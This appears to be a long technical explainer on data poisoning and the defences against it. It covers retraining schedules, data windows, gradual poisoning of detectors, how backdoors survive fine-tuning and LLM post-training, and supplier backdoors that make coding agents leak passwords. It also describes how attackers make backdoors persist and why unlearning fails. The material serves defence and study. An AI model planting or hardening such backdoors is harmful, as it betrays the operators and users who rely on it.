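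What a check stops also depends on the attacker. A spammer who never learns which messages the operator kept for training has to guess the check's threshold. An employee can look up the threshold and may be able to add examples after the checks have run.

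## Retraining frequency and the data kept between retrainings

Poisoned data has no effect until the operator trains a model on it. How soon that happens and how long the data influences the model depend on two separate settings, the retraining frequency and the length of the data window. A spam filter that retrains every night on the last four weeks of mail has a high frequency and a fairly short window, while one that retrains once a year on all the mail it has received has a low frequency and an unlimited window.

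Laishram and Phoha (2016), in *Curie*, distinguish two ways of keeping a model up to date. With periodic retraining, new data collects in a buffer, and the operator retrains the model on it after a fixed time or when accuracy falls below a set level. With incremental updating, the model updates on each new example as it arrives, so there is no buffer to inspect. If falling accuracy triggers retraining, an attacker may be able to influence the timing by sending inputs that the model gets wrong.

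### How often production models change

The best published figures come from *Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Xin, Miao and colleagues, 2021), which examined four months of records from 3,000 pipelines at Google. The pipelines belonged to hundreds of teams working on products such as advertising, maps and video recommendations, and together trained more than 450,000 models.

Most pipelines trained about one model a day, but a few very busy ones raised the average to seven. Just over 1% trained more than 100 a day, and some came close to a thousand. Only one in every four or five models went into service, and the average gap between releases was about 40 hours. A new model may stay unreleased because it is no better than the old one or fails a check. Some systems also limit how often they accept a new model.

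Many pipelines used a rolling window, training each model on the most recent batches of data, such as those from the last few days. Consecutive models shared about two thirds of their batches on average, partly because teams trained several versions of a model on the same data to compare them.

These figures are several years old and describe one company with unusually good infrastructure. But a new model every day or two was already ordinary there by 2021, which leaves little time to study each one.

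### What frequent retraining does for each side

If poison arrives at a random moment, the average wait until the next retraining is half the retraining interval. That is three and a half days for weekly retraining, 12 hours for daily retraining and less than two hours for a pipeline that retrains seven times a day. The attacker then has to wait for training and release. In the Google data, training took 168 hours on average, so some poison would have taken more than a week to reach users even in a pipeline that started training a new model every day.

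Frequent retraining also gives an attacker more chances. Suppose someone submits poisoned data before every retraining, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the operator's checks. The chance of at least one success in a year is about 41% with weekly retraining (1 − 0.99⁵²) and about 97% with daily retraining (1 − 0.99³⁶⁵). Real attempts are not independent, because a check that stops one batch will probably stop a similar one. But an attacker who can see whether each attempt worked will change the next batch, and daily retraining provides that feedback seven times as often as weekly retraining.

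Frequent retraining gives the operator less time to react. If two staff members need a day to test a new model properly, they can test every weekly release but not seven releases a day. At that rate, automated checks have to do the testing, but in the Google data only about half of the pipelines had the standard components that block a release when the data contains errors or the model performs badly.

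Frequent retraining helps the operator recover once someone has found the poisoned examples. After staff delete them, a system that retrains from scratch every night has a clean model by the next morning, while one that retrains every three months may run a poisoned model for weeks unless somebody intervenes. Fine-tuning the old model instead may not remove a backdoor.

Retraining can also hinder evasion by replacing the model that an attacker has been studying. But if the old and new models share most of their training data, they may well make the same mistakes, so an input that fools the old one may also fool the new one.

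### What the data window does

Suppose a system receives 10,000 examples a week and retrains every week. One attacker supplies 200 of the examples in week 1 and then stops, while another supplies 200 every week. The table gives the number of poisoned examples in the training set at the end of each week, with their share of the data in brackets.

| Attacker and data window | Week 1 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 10 |
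|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once, all data kept | 200 (2%) | 200 (0.5%) | 200 (0.4%) | 200 (0.2%) |
| Once, last four weeks kept | 200 (2%) | 200 (0.5%) | 0 | 0 |
| Every week, all data kept | 200 (2%) | 800 (2%) | 1,000 (2%) | 2,000 (2%) |
| Every week, last four weeks kept | 200 (2%) | 800 (2%) | 800 (2%) | 800 (2%) |

If the operator keeps all the data, the 200 poisoned examples from the single attack stay in the training set permanently, though their share falls every week. With a four-week window, they are gone in week 5. The persistent attacker's examples make up 2% of the data under either policy, but they number 2,000 after ten weeks if the operator keeps everything and never more than 800 with the window.

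Which policy is safer depends on whether the attack needs a certain share of the data or a certain number of examples. The four-week window is clearly better against a backdoor that needs a certain number. The tool-calling backdoors in *SilentCall*, for instance, often worked with about 1,000 poisoned examples and never with fewer than 750. If a similar threshold applied here, the persistent attacker would reach 1,000 in week 5 with all data kept, but would have to raise the pace to 250 a week to reach it within a four-week window. Without a window, even 20 examples a week would be enough after 50 weeks, and that pace could keep the attacker below most per-account submission limits.

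Changing the retraining frequency would not alter these maximum counts or the average time a poisoned example stays in use. The example is first used at the next retraining after it arrives, and it stays in use until the first retraining after the window has moved past it. Both delays average half the retraining interval, so they cancel out. With a four-week window, the example influences the models in service for four weeks on average, whether the operator retrains daily or weekly.

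### Poisoning in small steps

Regular retraining lets an attacker shift what a model classifies as normal a little each time. For example, a detector might learn the usual readings of a temperature sensor and raise an alarm if a reading is more than 10 degrees from the average of its training data. Genuine readings are about 100 degrees. An attacker who controls the sensor wants the detector to accept a reading of 150, which would currently cause an alarm.

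The operator retrains the detector weekly, using only readings that caused no alarm. In the first week the attacker reports 110, the highest value that the detector accepts. If the detector trains only on the last week's data, its average becomes 110, and the following week it accepts 120. After four retrainings it accepts 150. A longer window slows the attacker down, because older readings hold the average back:

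| Data used for each retraining | Retrainings until the detector accepts 150 |
|---|---|
| The last week | 4 |
| The last four weeks | 11 |
| Everything, starting with four weeks of genuine data | 242 |

The last attack would take more than four and a half years. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out the general rule for detectors of this kind, which accept anything within a distance r of the average. Let n be the number of examples in the training data at the start, and D the distance the attacker needs to move the average, measured in multiples of r. The number of poisoned examples needed is

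at least n × (e^D − 1) if the operator keeps all data,

n × D on average if the operator drops a random old example for each new one.

For n = 1,000 and a distance of D = 4, the attacker needs about 53,600 examples if all data is kept and 4,000 if the window is fixed. When all data is kept, each new example has less influence than the one before, so the number needed grows exponentially with the distance. With a fixed window, every new example has the same influence. Dropping the oldest example instead of a random one is no safer.

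However, keeping all the data makes a detector slow to follow genuine changes. If the true temperature rose by one degree a week, the detector that keeps all its data would fall further behind each week and start raising false alarms in week 17. The detector with a four-week window would stay within about 2.5 degrees of the true temperature. Operators retrain to follow such changes, so many cannot use an unlimited window. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large fixed window as a compromise.

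The formulas assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. Most outsiders supply only a fraction ν, and the honest examples keep pulling the average back. In that case, Kloft and Laskov proved, the expected shift never exceeds

ν / (1 − ν), in multiples of r,

however long the attack lasts. An attacker who supplies 5% of the temperature readings could move the average by about half a degree, and could continue for years without getting any further.

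This limit holds only while the detector keeps accepting honest data. Once an attacker supplies more than half of the readings, the average can move past 110. The detector then rejects the genuine readings at 100 as abnormal, so they no longer pull the average back. For this reason, Kloft and Laskov also analyse a detector that stops learning when its false-alarm rate exceeds a set threshold. Against this kind of attack, limiting each source's share of the data can protect the operator more than any choice of window.

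### Slow attacks in experiments

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) also describes a slower way to poison the Abilene network detector, called "boiling frog". The detector retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, excluding anything it had flagged. When trained on clean data, it missed 4% of denial-of-service attacks. After the attacker used junk traffic to raise the volume on the affected links by 5% each week for three weeks, it missed 50%.

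The slow attack adds a little more junk traffic each week. The operator would notice a large jump and leave it out of the next training set, but a small one stays in, and the retrained detector accepts a slightly larger one the following week. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) reports that slow poisoning can do as much damage as a one-week attack with far less junk traffic, although it takes longer. The paper also describes a detector based on medians, which a few extreme values hardly affect, and finds that poisoning did it little harm.

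*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) tested gradual poisoning on data from a small water treatment plant in Singapore that researchers use for experiments. The detector was a neural network that learned how the plant's sensors normally behave together. The attacker controlled one sensor and wanted to report a false water level without causing an alarm, so that a tank would overflow or a pump would run dry. The attacker also knew the detector's weights and retraining schedule.

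The researchers generated a series of false signals, each closer to the planned attack, and retrained the detector after every one. Each signal had to pass without an alarm, because the operator trained only on data that looked normal. They tried seven attacks against detectors that examined sequences of four lengths. The simpler of their two methods succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations, using between 1 and 39 false signals. Longer sequences usually made the attacker's task harder. One attack, which made a full tank look almost empty, needed 1 false signal against the detector with the shortest sequences and 32 against the one with the longest.

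The retraining frequency determines whether this attack is practical. In a test with artificial signals, the researchers ran two detectors side by side, one with short sequences and one with long ones, and raised an alarm if either flagged the signal. Fooling them separately took eight and five false signals, but fooling both at once took 62. At one retraining per signal, an attack with 62 signals would take about two months with daily retraining and more than a year with weekly retraining. Kravchik and colleagues point out that during a long attack, natural changes in the plant can undo the poisoning, and a human operator has more time to notice the attack.

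Lowering the alarm threshold also helped. It forced the attacker to take smaller steps, and many attacks then failed. On the full set of plant data, the researchers could reduce the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms, though the same reduction might cause them at a plant whose normal behaviour varies more.

An attacker who doesn't know when the operator retrains can still use this method. The attacker estimates the longest likely interval between retrainings and waits at least that long between steps, so that each step has entered the model before the next begins. Keeping the schedule secret therefore slows the attack but doesn't prevent it.

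### Models that learn continuously

Some systems update after every example or small batch. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, poisoned five such learners, which classified network traffic from internet-connected devices. They changed the labels of randomly chosen training examples and measured accuracy:

| Learner | Accuracy without poison | Accuracy with 40% of labels flipped |
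|---|---|---|
| Leveraging Bagging | 89.8% | 19.1% |
| Streaming Random Patches | 93.6% | 28.6% |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 94.2% | 83.9% |
| Hoeffding Tree | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 94.2% | 94.2% |

The last two learners scored exactly what a model would get by giving every example the more common label. Their apparent immunity probably means that they had learned nothing the poison could damage. The collapse of the first two is more informative, because 60% of the labels were still correct, and a learner that followed the majority would have withstood the poison.

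One possible reason is that many of these systems use a drift detector, which monitors errors and may reset the model when a rise suggests that conditions have changed. Nwokoye and colleagues warn that poisoned labels can produce such a rise and cause needless resets. Their drift detector raised no alarms for Leveraging Bagging on clean data and 15 at the 40% poisoning rate. But it also raised 13 for the Hoeffding Tree on clean data, so an alarm does not prove that an attack has occurred.

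Few outsiders could flip 40% of the labels, so the experiment gives little information about weaker attackers. The defence the researchers tested, training on additional poisoned examples, was unreliable. With it, Streaming Random Patches reached 90.6% accuracy when every label was flipped but only 11.2% when none were.

Continuous learning also lets the attacker tailor each batch to the current model. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang et al., 2021), the attacker first feeds the model batches that barely change its accuracy but make it more sensitive to a particular kind of update. A final poisoned batch then causes a sudden drop in accuracy. An operator who checks only accuracy after each update would see nothing wrong until that last batch.

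New data can also damage what a model learned long ago. In continual learning, a model learns a series of tasks, usually without keeping the old data, and tends to forget earlier tasks as it learns later ones. *PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023) describes an attack that causes this forgetting on purpose. In the simpler version of the attack, the attacker takes examples from an old task, gives them wrong labels and mixes them into the data for a new task. Poisoned examples can cause serious forgetting even when they make up only 1% of the new data.

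In the subtler version, the attacker slightly alters examples of the new task but leaves their labels correct. Each altered example then pushes the weights in the same direction as a mislabelled example of the old task would. Even an operator who carefully checked the old task's data is exposed while the model keeps learning from less trustworthy sources. A data window doesn't protect a model that carries its weights forward, because the old examples that would correct the damage are gone.

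### Holding new data back

The simplest safeguard is to wait before training on new data. During the delay, users can report abuse, moderators can close accounts, and volunteers can correct errors, as they do on Wikipedia. If a company removes half of the remaining poisoned examples this way each week, a two-week delay reduces an attacker's 200 examples to 50 before training.

Delaying new data by two weeks means the model is always two weeks behind. That is probably acceptable for a film recommender, but it may not be for a spam filter, because a new spam campaign can be over in days. A company could delay only the data that comes from the public and immediately use data it trusts, such as messages labelled by its own staff.

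A delay helps only if somebody learns something about the data during it. Nobody is likely to report a clean-label poisoned photograph, so it would look as harmless after two weeks as on the first day.

Collecting data in a buffer also lets the operator compare examples with one another. Laishram and Phoha place a filter between the buffer and the retraining step. It groups examples with similar features and removes those whose labels differ from the rest of their group, which is a sign of label flipping. A system that learns from each example as it arrives and then discards it cannot make this comparison.

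### Limiting how far each update can go

An operator can also limit how much one round of training changes the model. A common way is to add a penalty for moving away from the old weights. The new weights w_t are those that minimise

(average error on the new data) + ½ × h × (w_t − w_{t−1})²,

where w_{t−1} are the old weights and h sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a model has a single weight whose correct value is 100, and the error is half the squared distance between the weight and the value that best fits the new data. With h = 9, each update moves the weight a tenth of the way to that value. If the best fit for a poisoned batch is 200, the weight moves to 110 instead of 200. But the limit also slows recovery. After ten clean batches the weight is still at 103.5, whereas without the limit it would have returned to 100 after one. If every batch is poisoned, the weight reaches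 165 after ten updates and continues towards 200.

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied when limits of this kind can work against attackers who poison some of a long series of updates to raise a model's overall error. If the attacker poisons only a finite number of updates, a suitable defence can guarantee that the model eventually recovers, even if each attack is very large. If the attacker poisons a constant share of updates, such as one in every hundred, and always pushes in a consistent direction, the data looks just like data from a world that is really changing, and no penalty of this kind can guarantee recovery in every case, even when each push is small.

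When the attacker adds only random noise of limited size, the errors tend to cancel out, and the model can still converge. The theory therefore agrees with the experiments on slow poisoning, where a series of small, consistent steps was the hardest attack to stop. The theory covers attacks on overall accuracy but not backdoors.

Hu and Duan propose rejecting suspicious updates to defend against rare but large attacks. A large change in the weights could come from new poisoned data or from clean data correcting the effect of earlier poison. Their check therefore combines the last two updates in a way that removes the influence of everything before them. If the result is too large, the operator discards the update and keeps the old weights.

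### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, the operator gives the new model to a small share of users before everyone else. Suppose an email service that handles a million messages a day first uses its new filter on 1% of them. If the old filter wrongly blocks 3% of legitimate messages and the new one blocks 24%, one day of messages is more than enough to reveal the problem, and the other 99% never pass through the faulty filter.

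Like RONI, the trial would probably miss backdoors and attacks on a single future message. A staged release mainly defends against availability poisoning and against honest mistakes, which are much more common.

Slow poisoning is hard to see if the operator compares each model only with the one before it. Comparing the new model with one from several months earlier shows the accumulated change. Some of that change will be legitimate, so someone has to check which inputs the two models treat differently. In the temperature example, an engineer would notice that the new detector accepts 150 degrees and the old one did not.

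Rollback means returning to an earlier model when something goes wrong. It takes minutes if the operator has kept the old model, but that model's training data includes nothing more recent. A spam filter from six weeks ago will miss recent campaigns, so a spammer might benefit from forcing a rollback.

The operator also has to remove the poisoned examples from the stored data, or the next model will be trained on them too. That requires a record of when each example arrived and who supplied it. Recovery also requires a model from before the attack. If the operator keeps the last ten models and retrains daily, a backdoor that goes unnoticed for two weeks is in all ten. With weekly retraining, the same ten models go back more than two months. An operator who retrains often needs to keep some older models too, perhaps one from each month, together with the data needed to train a replacement.

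## Retraining from scratch or by fine-tuning

Deleting poisoned examples from storage does not change a model that has already learned from them. Retraining from scratch discards the old weights, so the new model learns only from the data still in storage, whereas fine-tuning starts from the old weights, including any changes the poison made.

Suppose a spam filter has a weight for every word and phrase, and blocks a message if its weights add up to more than zero. Poisoned emails have given an odd phrase a weight of −5, which is enough to get most spam containing it through. The operator then deletes those emails from the training data. Training adjusts a phrase's weight only when an email contains the phrase, and none of the clean emails contain this one. Fine-tuning on clean mail therefore leaves the weight at −5, while a filter trained from scratch on clean mail never learns it. Many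 training algorithms also shrink every weight slightly at each step, but if each step removes 0.0005% of the weight, halving it takes about 139,000 steps.

A neural network uses the same weights to process many different inputs. Training on clean pictures changes weights that the backdoor also relies on, so the backdoor often weakens, though how quickly varies a lot.

A data window gives less protection if the operator keeps fine-tuning the same model, because the model may still contain the backdoor after the poison has left the window. If the operator retrains from scratch but keeps all the data and doesn't know about the poison, every new model can learn the backdoor again. A new model can also pick up faults from the old one if the operator uses the old one to label the new training data or select which examples to keep.

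### How long backdoors survive fine-tuning

Early research on backdoors mostly assumed that a model never changes after it is trained. In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023) studied models that their owners keep fine-tuning, largely because it is faster than training from scratch. The paper cites figures of about an hour to fine-tune AlexNet, an early image network, and more than six days to train it from scratch.

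The researchers defined backdoor survivability as the largest number of updates after poisoning stops through which the attack success rate stays above a threshold, which they set at 50%. They counted 14 updates, so the highest possible score was 14.

They began with a theorem about models whose error is strongly convex, which means that it has a single lowest point and curves upwards in every direction from there, like the inside of a bowl. Suppose an operator fine-tunes a poisoned model on clean data. The number of training steps needed to bring its weights within a distance ε of a clean model's weights is

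α × γ_p / (ε × (α × σ_p + (1 − α) × σ_b)).

- α is the poisoned share of the original training data.
- γ_p limits how quickly the slope of the error on poisoned data can change, and so how hard the poison can pull on the weights.
- σ_p and σ_b measure how sharply the bowl curves for poisoned and clean (benign) data.

If both bowls have the same curvature σ, the formula reduces to α × γ_p / (ε × σ). With γ_p / σ = 10 and ε = 0.01, a model with 10% poison needs 100 steps and one with 20% needs 200. The theorem assumes that the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, starts high and shrinks, and that the clean data resembles the original data.

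A neural network's training loss doesn't have a single lowest point, so the team also ran experiments on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained a network on half of the training set and used the other half for 15 updates. To imitate changing conditions, they rotated the digits by a further 4 degrees at each update and gradually shifted the colours of the photographs. Without updates, accuracy would have dropped from 99% to 46% on the digits and from 92% to 74% on the photographs.

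The attacker poisoned the data once, either for the initial training or for the first update, and by default controlled 10% of that data. The researchers tried three triggers: a small patch (BadNets), an image blended into the whole picture (Blend) and a slight warping of the picture (WaNet).

All three backdoors weakened as clean updates continued. Those learned in the initial training usually lasted longer than those added by fine-tuning, probably because full training embeds them more broadly in the network. Backdoors with conspicuous triggers lasted longer than those with subtle ones, and backdoors faded sooner when the data changed faster.

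Up to a point, more poison made the backdoor last longer, as the theorem predicts. Beyond that point, survivability unexpectedly dropped, eventually to zero, for every attack on both datasets. The researchers did not find out why. Poisoning two or five updates in a row usually made the backdoor last longer.

Changing the learning rate was the most effective defence. Raising it from 0.005 to 0.5 reduced survivability to zero, but after 15 updates accuracy had fallen to 91% on the digits and 60% on the photographs. A schedule that raises the rate to 0.5 and brings it back down to zero within each update kept accuracy at 99% and 91%, and in most cases a single update pushed the backdoor below the 50% threshold. Training four times as long at each update had much less effect.

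A backdoor can have a survivability of zero and still work 40% of the time. Partial fading can also hide a backdoor from detection tools. One tool, Neural Cleanse, checks whether an unusually small change can make the model assign any picture to one particular class, and flags a model that scores above 2. Models with the BadNets backdoor scored 3.1 at first but 1.0 after one clean update, which was below the 1.5 of models without a backdoor.

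The experiments support the general claim that clean fine-tuning weakens backdoors, but they used small images and artificial changes, and few outsiders could supply 10% of a company's data. A company therefore can't use the results to predict how many updates its own model would need.

### Training only the last layer

Many operators download a network, freeze it and train only a new last layer. Schwarzschild and colleagues compared attacks on this setup with attacks on networks trained from scratch. They poisoned 1% of the images in both cases, 25 of 2,500 for the last layer and 500 of 50,000 for the full network. The table gives the success rates on CIFAR-10.

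| Attack | Last layer only, network known to attacker | Last layer only, network unknown | Whole network from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Witches' Brew | Not tested | Not tested | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

A network trained from scratch develops its own features, so the attacker has to guess what they will be. Witches' Brew was designed for this situation. It alters the poisoned images so that training on them pushes the network's weights toward misclassifying the target.

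However, training from scratch does not reliably prevent these attacks. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, Witches' Brew succeeded 32% of the time against networks trained from scratch, and Bullseye Polytope 44%. In that test, though, the attacker knew the type of network.

Keeping the frozen network secret helps less against an attacker with more poison. When 250 of the 2,500 images were poisoned, feature collision worked 17% of the time on an unknown network, and 69% of the time if the attacker designed the poison against several networks at once.

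Some earlier tests of transfer learning were unrealistic because the researchers used the same pictures to train the original network and to fine-tune it. When the two stages used different pictures, the success rate of the feature collision attack fell from 92% to 16%, while that of the Convex Polytope attack rose from 88% to 100%. A success rate from one set-up is therefore a poor guide to the rate in the other.

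Operators with little data may not be able to avoid transfer learning. With 2,500 images, three networks trained from scratch reached 60% to 69% accuracy, while the same designs with a frozen, pretrained network reached 75% to 80%. A small company may have to accept transfer learning's greater exposure to clean-label attacks because a model trained from scratch would be too inaccurate to use.

### Poison that outlasts a language model's later training

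After pretraining a chatbot on web text, developers fine-tune it on example conversations and on people's preferences between answers, a stage called post-training. They can check this data much more carefully than the web text, so post-training might undo the effects of poison that came from the web.

To test this, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They poisoned 0.1% of the tokens and then put the models through both kinds of post-training. They tried four attacks:

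- The model writes gibberish after a trigger.
- The model repeats the text it has been given, which may be private, after a trigger.
- The model obeys harmful requests that contain a trigger.
- The model prefers one product to another, or states a false fact, without any trigger.

Every attack except the harmful-request one still had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish backdoor was the strongest, and in some models it worked on every prompt that contained the trigger. Without the trigger, these models wrote as normally as unpoisoned ones.

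The backdoor for harmful requests did not make the models consistently less safe. The trigger changed their answers, but often into incoherent text. The researchers suggest that their models, which had about 5% of the usual pretraining, may have been too weak to learn such a complicated behaviour. A fully trained model might learn it, but would also be trained on far more clean text.

The gibberish attack persisted even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, or one million out of 100 billion. This seems to conflict with the results of Souly and colleagues, whose backdoors almost disappeared after simulated safety training. The form of the poison may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues wrote theirs as conversations, in formats copied from five existing families of chatbots, so it resembled the way people use the finished model. The effects of poison in ordinary web text may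 be easier to remove. The promotional comments that Graf and colleagues tested also lost most of their effect after fine-tuning.

In an earlier experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that safety training failed to remove backdoors that made a model misbehave. They had planted the backdoors by fine-tuning the model on a large amount of malicious data after pretraining. Zhang and colleagues point out that it isn't clear a real attacker would have this kind of access. Someone who supplies a finished model to other companies would have it, unlike someone who only posts text on the web.

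### Backdoors inherited from a supplier

A company that builds on someone else's model gets the weights but often not the training data. Without that data, it can't search for poisoned examples or retrain the model with them removed. If it wants to keep using the model, it has to rely on its own later training to remove any backdoor.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works for AI agents that fix software. A malicious supplier trains a model to send a file of passwords to an outside server whenever it sees a certain comment in the code. An unsuspecting developer fine-tunes the model on 5,000 records of successful repairs, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts new repairs and is rewarded according to how well it does.

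The researchers tested three models after each stage, using 100 situations that contained the trigger:

| Model size | As supplied | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning hardly changed what was left. In a second test, which put the trigger at the earliest point in the agent's work, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. The increase was only six cases, and the researchers don't know whether it would recur. *Malice in Agentland*, a 2025 study that they cite, also found that reinforcement learning made agents better at their tasks without weakening the backdoor.

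A success rate of 7% is still useful to an attacker who can put the trigger in many places. If an agent encounters the trigger ten times, the chance of at least one theft is about 52%, assuming the outcomes are independent.

The researchers use a standard approximation to explain why clean training weakens a backdoor at all. Let g_c be the slope of the error on clean examples, which tells the training algorithm how to change each weight, and g_b the slope of the error on inputs with the trigger, where "error" means failing to do what the attacker wants. After one step of clean training with learning rate η,

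new backdoor error ≈ old backdoor error − η × (g_b · g_c).

The product g_b · g_c is negative if the changes that help with normal work harm the backdoor. If it is close to zero, clean training has little effect on the backdoor. The product was negative for all three models as supplied, so clean training began by weakening the backdoor. An attacker can prepare a model before releasing it so that the backdoor survives clean training better. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the backdoor's final success rate from 20% to 76%.

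The largest model solved 101 of 300 standard programming tasks before the researchers planted the backdoor, but only 20 afterwards. A developer who checked the model against the supplier's advertised score would have seen that something was wrong. The same check would not have revealed a problem in the smaller models, because they solved none of the tasks before and a few afterwards.

Freezing the supplier's network and training only a new last layer gives even less protection, because the weights that detect the trigger never change. Whether the new layer learns to respond to the trigger depends on the attack and the task.

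### Removing poison after someone finds it

Retraining a large model from scratch may be too slow or expensive. A cheaper alternative is machine unlearning, which adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if certain examples had never been in its training data. Researchers developed it mainly to handle people's requests to delete their personal data.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions. Each method received a complete list of the poisoned examples and could use up to 10% of the original training computation. No method worked against every attack.

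The results were best for availability poisoning. In one test on CIFAR-10, 1,250 poisoned images had reduced accuracy to 69.6%. Continuing to train on the clean images raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% of a model retrained without the poison. Retraining only the last few layers lowered accuracy to 43.3%. Gradient ascent, which is meant to reverse what the model learned from the poisoned examples, reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing.

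Targeted poisoning was harder to remove. Continuing to train on clean images kept overall accuracy high, but the model usually still misclassified the attacker's chosen picture. An operator who checked only accuracy would wrongly conclude that the repair had worked. Gradient ascent helped against targeted poisoning of the image classifier, but not against a backdoor in a small language model.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested two explanations on simple linear models. One is that poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary examples do, so undoing them takes more steps than the budget allows. The other is that poisoned examples move the weights in a direction that clean data hardly affects, as with the odd phrase in the spam filter.

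The usual privacy tests, which use a model's answers to estimate whether it was trained on a certain example, may fail to reveal that poison remains. Most of the eight methods did well on them. A more sensitive test used training images to which faint random noise had been added, and checked whether the model still reacted to that particular noise. It found traces of the images with every method.

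More recent work reports similar results. *MUBox* (2025) compared unlearning methods and found that their success against known poison varied greatly with the attack and its settings. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers use the term "unlearning" too loosely, and says that unlearning still often fails to remove the effects of poison. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) shows that unlearning can even help an attacker by activating a dormant backdoor.

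### When only some of the poison is known

An operator who discovers an attack will rarely find every poisoned example. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor with 500 poisoned images, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, then deleted different shares of them and retrained from scratch. Retraining brought no improvement when they deleted less than 80% of the poisoned images. About 100 leftover images were enough for the new model to learn the backdoor again.

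The number of poisoned examples that an operator can safely miss depends on the attack. Tran and colleagues, for example, disabled a different backdoor even though more than a fifth of the poison remained. An operator who has found only part of the poison should therefore look for more before retraining the model in full. One option could be the method by Han and colleagues, which starts from a few known poisons.

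One unlearning method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, can work with much less information. It shrinks the weights that matter far more to the known poison than to the rest of the data. In tests by Goel and colleagues, it removed the backdoor when they had identified only 50 of the 500 poisoned images. But it reduced accuracy on other images by about nine percentage points on CIFAR-10, and by about three on a similar dataset with 100 classes. Schoepf and Foster (2024) improved the method in *Potion*, cutting the average loss of accuracy in their tests from 5.68% to 1.41%.

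The original method failed completely against an attack that swapped labels between two classes, such as cats and dogs. The method could find and shrink the few weights that the backdoor depended on heavily, but the confusion between the two classes was spread over many weights, none of which stood out as much.

An operator may be able to avoid full retraining if they can test a repair that takes less computation. If investigators have found the trigger, they can add it to a few hundred inputs and see whether the repaired model still reacts. If they know only that someone tampered with the data, they have no reliable way to confirm that a backdoor is gone, and retraining without the suspicious data is safer.

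Full retraining can start from an existing model instead of random weights. A company that finds poison in its own fine-tuning data can go back to the model it started from and repeat only the fine-tuning. If the poison is scattered throughout a language model's pretraining data, the developer usually has no clean version to return to, because the model has been learning from the poison almost from the start.

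An operator can reduce the retraining needed to remove examples later by dividing the data among many models that vote, as in Deep Partition Aggregation. With 50 models, removing one poisoned example means retraining only one of them. This advantage disappears when many examples are poisoned. If 250 poisoned examples are spread at random, the chance that any given model has none of them is (49/50)²⁵⁰, or about 0.6%, so the operator will probably have to retrain all 50.

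### What each method leaves behind

The table assumes that the operator trains on clean data apart from the poison named at the top of each column.

| Method | Operator's own poisoned data, still stored and used | Operator's own poisoned data, deleted or outside the data window | Backdoor in a supplier's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | The new model can learn the attack again, even from a small remainder | The attack is gone, unless the old model labels or selects the new data | Avoided, because the operator doesn't use the supplier's weights |
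| Fine-tuning all the weights | Each update can renew the attack | Backdoors often fade, but may keep working part of the time; targeted errors can remain | Often weaker, but not reliably removed |
| Training a new last layer on a frozen network | The new layer can learn the attack, especially if the attacker knows the network | The attack is gone if the operator trains the layer from random weights and the frozen network is clean | The frozen network keeps the backdoor, and the new layer may respond to it |

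## Validation of inputs at inference

An operator can also check inputs as they reach the deployed model. This helps only against attacks in which the attacker has to get an input to the model. Evasion attacks always require this, and backdoor attacks require an input that contains the trigger. In targeted poisoning, the chosen input arrives without the attacker's help. For example, a rival of the attacker sends in a bid, and the poisoned spam filter hides it. Availability poisoning makes the model fail on ordinary inputs, so checking them reveals nothing suspicious.

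An input check can stop a backdoor that the training checks missed. Suppose the training checks miss the poison half the time, and the input check misses 5% of triggers. An attacker who sends one trigger then succeeds at most 2.5% of the time. If the misses are independent, an attacker who sends ten triggers has about a 20% chance that at least one works. However, the input check will probably catch nine or ten of them, and each one it catches gives staff a sample for testing a repaired model.

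### Getting the trigger to the model

Someone who can poison the training data can't always deliver the trigger to the deployed model. For example, a photographer who sells portraits to a face-recognition company may never stand in front of the cameras that use its model. But other people can deliver the trigger for the attacker. An AI agent that repairs software reads whatever code its user gives it, so an attacker who hides a trigger in a public code library can reach the agent through the library's users, without an account with the agent's operator.

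Physical delivery is often easier for a backdoor than for evasion. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) give the examples of black-rimmed glasses that make a face-recognition system identify the wearer as someone else, and a sticker that makes a car misread a stop sign. The attacker chooses the trigger and can make it large enough to work at different distances and in different light. Many evasion attacks rely on tiny changes to pixels, which a camera may not pick up. Among the published attacks that Shapira and colleagues collected, digital attacks succeeded more often than physical ones in every field that had both.

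### Format and range limits

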